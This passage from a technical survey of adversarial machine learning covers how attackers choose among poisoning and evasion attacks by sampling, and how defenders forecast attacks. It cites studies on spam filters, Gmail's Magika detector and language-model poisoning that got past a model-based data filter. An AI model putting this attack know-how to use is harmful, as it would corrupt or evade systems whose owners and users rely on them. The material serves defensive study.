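The formula for two attacks has a counterpart for long lists. It comes from the published version of the same paper, by Kleywegt, Shapiro and Homem-de-Mello (2002), and Shapiro states it in his 2001 overview. Let $|X|$ be the number of available attacks, and suppose the attacker will accept any attack whose expected utility is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. They solve the averaged problem to within $\delta$, which must be smaller than $\varepsilon$. They then get an acceptable attack with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if

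$$N \;\ge\; \frac{3\sigma^2}{(\varepsilon-\delta)^2}\,\ln\frac{|X|}{\alpha}.$$

To find $\sigma^2$, take each unacceptable attack, compute the variance of its difference from a best attack in the same scenario, and use the largest of these variances. The result assumes that

- the list of attacks is finite,
- the scenarios are independent draws from the distribution that defines the true expected utility,
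- extreme differences between attacks are exponentially rare (formally, the difference has a finite moment generating function near zero), and
- $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small.

For 7,776 attacks, a tolerance of 0.01, an exact solver and 95 percent confidence, the logarithm is 12.0. If the utilities have a correlation of 0.95, $\sigma^2$ is 0.025 and the attacker needs about 9,000 scenarios. If the utilities are uncorrelated, $\sigma^2$ is 0.5 and the attacker needs about 180,000.

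The required number of scenarios grows only with the logarithm of the number of attacks. A hidden Markov model with 30 symbols and 30 time steps has about $2 \times 10^{44}$ possible attacks, but with the same variance and tolerance the requirement rises from 9,000 scenarios to about 79,000. An attacker on a large model could therefore draw enough scenarios to rank every attack fairly well. The obstacle is that the guarantee also assumes the attacker can solve the averaged problem to within $\delta$. A solver error of 0.005 quadruples the required sample, and with an error of 0.01 or more the guarantee no longer applies. In the largest hidden Markov experiment, four of the five search methods did worse on average at disruption than leaving the data alone, which is far outside any useful tolerance.

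For attacks that change real numbers, as in the Gaussian models, Shapiro derives a similar estimate by covering the allowed region with a fine grid. The required number of sampled models grows in proportion to the number of values the attacker can change.

Shapiro calls such estimates too conservative for practical calculations. One reason is that the formula combines the largest variance with the smallest gap that matters, though these usually belong to different attacks. For example, the difference between the best attack and leaving the data alone may vary widely across models, but if the average difference is large, a small sample is enough to detect it.

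Some problems require very large samples even without a near tie. Kleywegt and Shapiro give an example with three options, restated here for an attacker. Doing nothing yields 0. Attack J gains 1, except in a rare event with a probability of 1 in 1,001, when it loses 2,000. Attack K loses 2, except in the same rare event, when it gains 1,000. Both attacks lose about 1 on average, so the attacker should do nothing. But with 500 sampled scenarios or fewer, the attacker always chooses wrongly, because J looks best if the sample misses the rare event and K looks best if the sample includes it.

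The guarantee covers this case, because the variance of about 4,000 raises the required sample to roughly 50,000. But an attacker who estimates the variance from a sample without the rare event will think a handful of scenarios is enough. If the rare event is the victim discovering the attack, this attacker will wrongly conclude that J is safe.

Some attackers may have a strict condition, such as never setting off an alarm. *On sample average approximation for two-stage stochastic programs without relatively complete recourse* (2019) extends the finite-set result to choices that are unworkable in some scenarios. If an attack violates the condition in at least a share $\eta$ of scenarios, the chance that it meets the condition in all $N$ sampled scenarios is at most $(1-\eta)^N$. With 7,776 attacks, about 1,200 sampled scenarios are enough to be 95 percent sure that no attack with a violation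 rate of 1 percent or more meets the condition in all of them.

### Testing the winner on fresh scenarios

An attacker can remove the selection bias by testing the winner again on scenarios not used to choose it. Kleywegt and Shapiro suggest using a larger sample for this test, since evaluating one option takes much less work than searching through all of them. In the small hidden Markov model, scoring every attack on 10,000 scenarios took nearly 78 million runs of the victim's inference. Testing the winner on a million new scenarios would take only a million more runs and reduce the standard error from 0.005 to 0.0005.

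This gives the attacker an unbiased estimate of the winner's utility but doesn't tell them whether a better attack exists. For that, they can estimate the optimality gap, which is the difference between the best attainable expected utility and that of the chosen attack:

1. Draw several independent sets of scenarios, find the best attack on each set, and record its score there.
2. Average these winning scores. On any set, the winning score is at least as high as the score of the truly best attack, so the average tends to exceed the best attainable utility.
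3. Subtract the chosen attack's score on fresh scenarios.

On average, the result is at least as large as the true gap. Adding 1.645 times its standard error gives an approximate 95 percent upper confidence limit on the true gap.

This limit is least informative when attacks are nearly tied. Suppose again that all 7,776 attacks have an expected utility of 0.5, with uncorrelated outcomes. The winning scores on 20 sets of 10,000 scenarios would average about 0.519, and the chosen attack would score about 0.500 on a million fresh scenarios. The estimated gap would be 0.019, and its upper limit about 0.020, even though the chosen attack is as good as any other. Kleywegt and Shapiro acknowledge that their estimate can be large for an optimal choice. Larger sets reduce the upward bias in the winning scores. The attacker can also score the chosen attack on the same 20 sets, which usually makes the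 estimate less noisy because errors common to all attacks cancel.

The calculation is also slow, because the attacker must repeat the whole search for each set. The searches in the small hidden Markov model generally took 30 to 55 minutes, so 20 of them would take 10 to 18 hours. A worse problem in larger models is that a heuristic search may miss the best attack on each set. The winning scores would then be too low, and the estimated gap may be smaller than the true one, so an attacker could believe that a poor attack is nearly optimal.

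Repeating the search also helps because each set of scenarios may produce a different candidate. Kleywegt and Shapiro offer a rule for deciding when to stop. If the attacker initially considers every probability of improvement equally likely, after 50 consecutive searches without a better candidate they can be 95 percent sure that the next search has at most a 5.7 percent chance of finding one. The rule applies only to searches with the same number of scenarios, so a larger sample might still lead to a better attack.

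### Deciding which differences are too small to matter

Trying to identify the single best attack can waste a lot of computation. If two attacks with the standard deviation and correlation above differ by 0.0001 instead of 0.01, separating them takes nearly 7 million shared scenarios. Ranking-and-selection procedures avoid this by having the attacker specify an indifference zone, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. With a zone of 0.01, about 680 scenarios are enough for two attacks. The attacker will then probably pick the better attack if the true gap is larger than 0.01, and can accept either one if it is smaller.

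Kleywegt and Shapiro use a two-stage procedure of this kind to choose among the candidates from repeated searches. The first stage discards candidates that are clearly worse. The second draws more scenarios for the rest, with the number based on how much their results vary, and picks the candidate with the highest average. The final choice is within the specified tolerance of the best candidate with at least the chosen probability. This guarantee doesn't cover attacks that none of the searches found.

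El-Amine uses a method that concentrates samples on the strongest options. Each option other than the current leader receives samples in proportion to $(\sigma_i/\Delta_i)^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its utility and $\Delta_i$ is its distance behind the leader. An option 0.01 behind therefore gets 100 times as many samples as an equally variable one 0.1 behind. The method also computes a lower bound on the probability that the leader is truly the best, by subtracting each rival's probability of being better from 1.

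A near tie can make this bound low even when the leading strategy is the best one. In a game where two commanders divide their forces among three battlefields, the two best strategies had estimated utilities of 0.0660 and 0.0630, with standard errors of 0.0036 and 0.0049. The leader was optimal, but the probability that the second was better was 31 percent, so the bound was 57 percent. Treating the two strategies as one raised it to 88 percent. Because of such cases, El-Amine stops each trial when the estimates of the leading strategies have settled, rather than requiring a high probability of correct selection.

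### When picking the wrong attack costs little

The argument that near ties are harmless, because a wrong choice loses only the gap in expected utility, can be made precise. The expected loss is the gap multiplied by the probability of a wrong choice:

$$\Delta\;\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{N}}{s}\right) \;\le\; 0.17\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The expected loss is largest when the gap is about $0.75\,s/\sqrt{N}$, because choosing the worse attack matters less when the gap is smaller, and a larger gap is easier to detect. With 100 shared scenarios and a correlation of 0.95, the expected loss is at most 0.0027 for any gap.

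A similar limit applies to long lists of attacks. The winner's score is at least as high as the score of the truly best attack, so the expected loss can't exceed the winner's average overestimate. For 7,776 attacks with 10,000 scenarios, this overestimate is at most about 0.019 with separate scenarios and 0.004 with shared ones at the same correlation.

Kleywegt and Shapiro's experiments support this argument. They studied a contractor who chooses which of 10 or 20 projects to accept without knowing how much capacity each will need. They repeated the search 1,000 times for each sample size. As the sample size grew, the chance of finding the exact optimum rose much more slowly in problems built to have many nearly optimal choices than in random problems. But the chance of finding a choice within 5 percent of the optimum rose quickly in both.

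The argument is sound for someone who will certainly attack, whose utility function includes everything they care about, and whose prior is accurate. If any of these conditions fails, the error can matter a lot.

### Attacking, comparing methods and predicting attacks

Doing nothing has a known utility of zero, while the estimated utility of the top-scoring attack is biased upwards, so comparing the two makes the attacker act too often. Suppose each of the 7,776 attacks has a true expected utility of −0.01. If each attack is scored on its own 10,000 scenarios, the top-scoring one appears to yield about +0.009, and the attacker almost always goes ahead. If all the attacks are scored on the same 10,000 scenarios and their utilities have a correlation of 0.95, the attacker still goes ahead about 12 percent of the time. Testing the top-scoring attack on a million fresh scenarios would put its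 estimated utility 20 standard errors below zero, and the attacker would abstain.

The attacker loses only 0.01 from each mistaken attack, so the argument about small losses still holds for a single decision. An attacker who repeats the mistake against 100 victims loses one unit in total. Without the mistake, those victims would not have been attacked at all.

Small differences between the reported scores of search methods may also be noise. In their tests of how a model's size affects each method, Caballero and colleagues estimated the effect of disruption attacks on hidden Markov models from 500 simulations for each of ten runs, and put the highest value for each problem in bold. For the model with 30 states, 10 symbols and 10 time steps, the average divergences were 1.520 and 1.518 for the two versions of augmented simulation and 1.517 for random-greedy enumeration. If the damage comes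 from one forged symbol that fails 5 percent of the time, each average has a standard error of about 0.005, which is larger than the differences between them. Both versions of augmented simulation changed exactly one symbol on average, so they may well have found the same attack and received different scores by chance. The paper counts how often each method came first, which gives such differences the same weight as large ones. Scoring all the final attacks on the same simulated outcomes would have ensured that identical attacks received the same score.

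Near ties also make attacks hard to predict. With a gap of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.95, an attacker who samples 25 shared scenarios picks the better attack 62 percent of the time, and one who samples 680 picks it 95 percent of the time. Even a defender who knows the attacker's exact prior and goals can't predict which attack will come without knowing how many scenarios the attacker sampled. Two nearly tied attacks can also look very different. In the loan attack, the altered credit balance jumped between the two ends of its range as the sample grew.

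El-Amine warns that sampling error could also mislead the defender into predicting that the adversary will choose a poor strategy. The defender would then overestimate their own utility and might choose the wrong strategy. He suggests that risk-averse defenders could estimate a range for the probability of each adversary strategy and plan for the worst case within those ranges.

### Why more samples can't correct a wrong prior

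All these methods measure how close the attacker's choice is to the best attack under the attacker's own prior. If that prior is wrong, drawing more scenarios can make the choice worse. Suppose attack A is truly better than attack B by 0.01, but B is better by 0.01 under the attacker's prior. If the attacker tests both attacks on the same scenarios and their results have a correlation of 0.95, the chance of picking A falls as the sample grows.

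| Shared scenarios | Chance of picking A with a correct prior | Chance of picking A with the wrong prior |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 62% | 38% |
| 100 | 74% | 26% |
| 680 | 95% | 5% |

The attacker cannot detect this by sampling more scenarios from the same prior. B will still look better in them, the estimated optimality gap will be small, and the finite-set guarantee will hold, because it defines the best attack by the distribution the scenarios come from. In the house-price experiments of Caballero and colleagues, the attacker who expected prices at twice their true level lost most of the disruption, and drawing a million models instead of 1,000 would not have recovered it.

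In the earlier comparison of attacks B and C, a small error in the prior made it pointless to draw more than about 600 scenarios. In general, if such an error could shift the gap between two attacks by $b$, the Monte Carlo error falls to $b$ when $N$ reaches $(s/b)^2$. For a shift of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.95, that takes only 250 scenarios. An indifference zone much narrower than $b$ would also make little sense.

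It is more useful to check whether the ranking stays the same under other plausible priors. This often requires no new runs of the victim's model, because the attacker can reuse the recorded utilities and weight each scenario by its probability under the new prior divided by its probability under the old one. This works well if the priors are similar, but if they differ a lot, a few scenarios receive most of the weight and the estimates become noisy. If the ranking changes between plausible priors, the attacker needs better information about the victim, such as data from a similar source or a few observed outputs.

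## What a defender gains from the attacker's uncertainty

A defender may benefit from the attacker's ignorance by keeping the model's parameters secret or changing them at random. A defender who doesn't know the attacker can also average over the attackers they might face, much as an attacker can average over the models the victim might be using. Adversarial risk analysis applies this idea to the defender's problem.

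### Forecasting an attack by solving the attacker's problem

Game theory usually assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs, which is doubtful when one side is a criminal. Adversarial risk analysis drops that assumption and treats the attacker's choice as a random event whose probabilities the defender has to work out:

1. Sample a possible attacker, with particular gains, costs and beliefs about the defender's model.
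2. Find the attack that maximises this attacker's expected utility.
3. Repeat many times. The share of sampled attackers who choose an attack is its estimated probability.
4. Choose the response with the highest expected utility under these probabilities.

Step 2 contains the attacker's whole problem, so the amount of computation grows quickly. In El-Amine's example, where two sides divide resources among several targets, an exact solution takes about a million computations with two targets and 10 quadrillion with five. The attacker's beliefs may also include beliefs about what the defender expects, which creates a regress. In practice, the defender stops at the level where they run out of information.

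Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, applied the method to spam. Their spammer can add one innocent-looking word to a message before the filter reads it. Let $x'$ be the message received, and let $q(x \to x')$ be the forecast probability that a spammer with message $x$ would turn it into $x'$. If both kinds of error are equally costly, the filter flags $x'$ when

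$$p(\text{spam}) \sum_{x} q(x \to x')\, p(x \mid \text{spam}) \;>\; p(\text{legitimate})\, p(x' \mid \text{legitimate}),$$

where the sum covers $x'$ itself and every message that would become $x'$ with one more word. An ordinary filter would use only $p(x' \mid \text{spam})$ in place of the sum.

The researchers used 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and recorded which of 54 words each one contained. They trained on three quarters of the emails, attacked the spam in the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. In the last two rows below, the filter samples only some of the possible original messages to save time.

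| Filter, under attack | Accuracy | Legitimate mail flagged | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (naive Bayes) | 76.1% | 6.8% | 50.0% |
| With attack forecast | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% |
| Forecast, half of the originals | 90.5% | 2.7% | 19.9% |
| Forecast, a tenth of the originals | 84.1% | 1.6% | 37.0% |

The paper prints 0.680 as the ordinary filter's false alarm rate, but only 0.068 fits that filter's accuracy. With two added words, the ordinary filter missed every spam message in two other email collections, while the new filter missed 31 percent in one and 6 percent in the other.

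The new filter even beat the ordinary filter's results on unattacked mail. The simulated spammers almost always add a word, because it costs them little, so the new filter gives little weight to the possibility that a spam message arrived unaltered. That helps only if real spammers behave as forecast. The spammer in the main experiment did, because the researchers set its gains and costs to the averages of the defender's beliefs. In the hidden Markov experiments, it was the attacker whose prior was right on average.

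Naveiro and colleagues also tested their filter against spammers whose beliefs differed from the forecast, and its accuracy stayed above 87 percent throughout. A game-theoretic filter that assumed one fixed set of beliefs did about as well when the spammer held those beliefs, but worse when the spammer's beliefs were very different.

*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up study on malware, separated the effect of forecasting the attacker's choice from that of merely allowing for tampering. Attacks on one of 76 features cut a classifier's accuracy from 68 to 52 percent. Treating all possible original inputs as equally likely left accuracy at 52 percent, while modelling the attacker's choice restored it to 66 percent. Here too, the simulated attacker matched the defender's beliefs on average.

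A defender can improve its beliefs about the attacker by studying past attacks. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) proves that for linear models this can't identify the attacker, because any observed attack is optimal for many combinations of knowledge, capability and goal. But the defender may not need the right combination, since defences built on the inferred attackers achieved about 90 to 100 percent of the improvement that the true attacker's details would have allowed. The method assumes that the defender has the original version of each corrupted input and knows the general form of the attacker's optimisation problem.

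### When ten attacks are nearly tied

A forecast is most useful when one attack is clearly worth more to the attacker than the others. Suppose an attacker has ten options, and attack 1 is worth slightly more than the other nine, which are equal. The sampled attackers value each option differently because their beliefs, costs and Monte Carlo errors differ. Assume these valuations vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05.

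Each successful attack does one unit of harm. The defender can either block attack 1 completely or use a general measure that reduces the harm from every attack by 30 percent. For now, the attacker doesn't see which option the defender chooses.

| Average lead of attack 1 | Probability of attack 1 | Expected harm if the defender blocks it | Expected harm with the general measure |
|---|---|---|---|
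| 0.01 | 13% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.70 |

With a lead of 0.01, each of the other attacks has a probability of nearly 10 percent, so blocking the most likely one achieves very little. The general measure is better whenever the most likely attack has a probability below 30 percent. The case for the general measure is even stronger if the attacker can see the defence, because the attacker loses only 0.01 by switching away from a blocked attack, and the victim still suffers the full harm.

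The defender should also weight each attack's probability by the harm it would do. If one of the nine less likely attacks does ten times as much harm as each of the others, it accounts for just over half of the expected harm in the first row. Blocking that attack is then better than both other plans, provided the attacker doesn't notice.

### Training against a distribution of attacks

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, turn the forecast into a general defence for Bayesian models. They describe the attacker by a probability distribution $p(x' \mid x, \theta)$ over the corrupted versions $x'$ of an input $x$. Their reactive defence works backwards from a received input to its possible originals, as the spam filter does. Their proactive defence changes the training instead. It replaces the likelihood of each training label $y_i$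 by an average over simulated attacks,

$$p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(\cdot \mid x_i, \theta)}\bigl[p(y_i \mid x', \theta)\bigr],$$

so the model learns to give the right answer across the whole distribution. Ordinary adversarial training uses a single attack on each example, the worst one it can find.

The main test used handwritten digits. The table shows accuracy on clean images, under a strong 50-step gradient attack, and under an attack also designed to make the model uncertain.

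| Defence | Clean | Gradient attack | Attack on accuracy and certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 53% |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 60% |
| One-step attacks with random noise | 96% | 67% | 84% |
| Mixture of attack types | 97% | 70% | 87% |
| Attacks generated by a second network | 96% | 60% | 83% |
| Reactive, adaptive version | 89% | 81% | 84% |

Most of the improvement over adversarial training came with the random noise. Mixing attack types added only 3 points against the gradient attack, and the results for noise alone had a standard deviation of 6 points, so this test is weak evidence that variety itself helps. The baseline is also easy to beat because it was trained on one-step attacks, whereas adversarial training normally uses several steps. The reactive defence held up best against the gradient attack, but it lowers accuracy on clean images and needs the whole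 training set for every prediction.

The gains were larger in a regression on wine quality. Under the most damaging attack, the typical error rose from 0.75 to 22.5 without a defence, from 0.76 to 8.6 with adversarial training, from 0.74 to 1.5 with the mixture, and from 0.79 to 0.96 with the second network.

The attackers in these tests knew the model's parameters, so the results show what a defender gains by accounting for uncertainty about the attack. They do not measure how much the attacker's uncertainty about the parameters would add to that gain.

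Both defences also deal only with corrupted inputs. The spam-filter study named poisoning as an extension in 2018, and Naveiro and colleagues' 2026 paper on steering decisions still calls it the next step. Poisoning is a much larger problem. Against one-word attacks, the spam filter must consider at most 55 possible originals. An attacker who deletes any seven of 919 records has about $10^{17}$ choices, and the defender no longer has the deleted records.

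A defender who correctly predicts the attack may still fail to stop it. Draganov and colleagues gave a language model a full description of their poisoning method and its target, then used that model to filter the training data. The poison still worked. It also worked after another model had paraphrased every answer. They recommend that developers also audit the trained model.

### The case for keeping parameters secret

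In the invented example with three candidate models, secrecy reduced the attacker's expected gain from 0.66 to 0.50. Secrecy can also prevent an attack altogether if attacking takes enough resources. Suppose an attack takes resources worth 0.55. An attacker who knows the model attacks only if it is Model 1, where attack A yields 0.9, so the expected damage is $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. An attacker who doesn't know the model expects at most 0.50 from any attack, so they don't attack.

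The clearest recent measurement comes from an attack that used corrupted inputs. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published the network, including its parameters, so Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, could compute their attack on an exact copy. They fooled the network in 90 percent of cases by changing 13 bytes of a file. The success rate was 35 percent against a retrained network with unknown weights, but an attacker who trained more surrogate networks could raise it to nearly 90 percent.

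The main objection to secrecy is that an attacker's surrogate only has to resemble the victim's model, whereas a wrong guess at a password is useless however close it is. Attacks on image networks carry over partly between architectures, and some poison for language models needs no knowledge of the victim's parameters. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) makes a similar point about hiding the defence. Its attacker doesn't know which defence the victim uses, but gets past existing defences by balancing damage against the general risk of detection.

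Secret parameters can also leak through theft, publication or the model's answers to queries. Defenders can respond by changing the model regularly, an approach called moving target defence. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) proposes a pool of networks that jointly check sensor data and are updated regularly, so that whatever an attacker has learned about the parameters becomes outdated. But the changes can become predictable. In another power-grid study, *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026), the detection rate fell as the attacker collected more past measurements.

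Secrecy still has some value despite both objections. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should make attacks harder until the machine-learning component is no longer the easiest part of the system to attack. They report that even a well-resourced attacker needed 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time against the improved version of Magika that Google deployed. Relying on secrecy alone is dangerous. In the three-model example without attack costs, a second defence that halves the harm under every model also halves the extra damage from a leak, from 0.16 to 0.08.

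### Secrecy and randomness against poisoning

To keep a poisoner uncertain about the model's parameters, the defender has to hide whatever will determine them, such as the training settings and the rest of the data. The evidence that this helps is thin. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) mentions a "severe performance drop" for poison designed on surrogate models, but it takes that finding from an earlier benchmark and tests only informed attackers. *Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack* (2025) reports that poisoning cut the accuracy of a jointly trained model to 5 percent and that the defence raised it to as much as 88 percent. But that defence excludes suspicious participants and doesn't hide or change parameters.

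No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate the effect of secrecy on ordinary training-data poisoning. The *FedPoisonTTP* experiment comes closer, but its models keep adjusting while in use.

Retraining with a new random seed makes knowledge of the old parameters obsolete, but the poison stays in the data. A defender could train several networks and take a majority vote of their predictions. If the poison succeeds in 30 percent of independent training runs, it succeeds in a majority of five networks only 16 percent of the time. Voting helps the attacker if the poison succeeds in 70 percent of runs, because the figure for five networks rises to 84 percent.

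A better reason to randomise comes from theory and doesn't depend on secrecy. Suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and must guess one more. The attacker knows the result of that extra toss and may change 100 of the 10,000. A learner who guesses whichever side came up more often will be wrong about 98 percent of the time, because the attacker can nearly always reverse the majority.

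The learner can instead draw a threshold at random between 40 and 60 percent, and guess heads if the share of heads exceeds it. Changing 1 percent of the tosses then alters the guess only if the threshold falls between the original and altered shares of heads, which has a probability of 5 percent. The attack raises the learner's error from 50 to 55 percent. Seeing the threshold doesn't help the attacker, who can't move the share of heads any further. The random threshold slightly increases the error on clean data, from 45 to 47.5 percent for a coin that lands heads 55 percent of the time.

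*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* proves that for any learner that relies on hidden random choices, there is another with an equally good guarantee even if the attacker sees those choices. The smallest increase in error that a learner can guarantee is roughly $\sqrt{d\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the share of poisoned records and $d$ measures how flexible the class of models is. With 1 percent of the data poisoned, this reaches 1, the maximum possible, when $d$ is 100, so the guarantee is useful for simple models but not for a large neural network.
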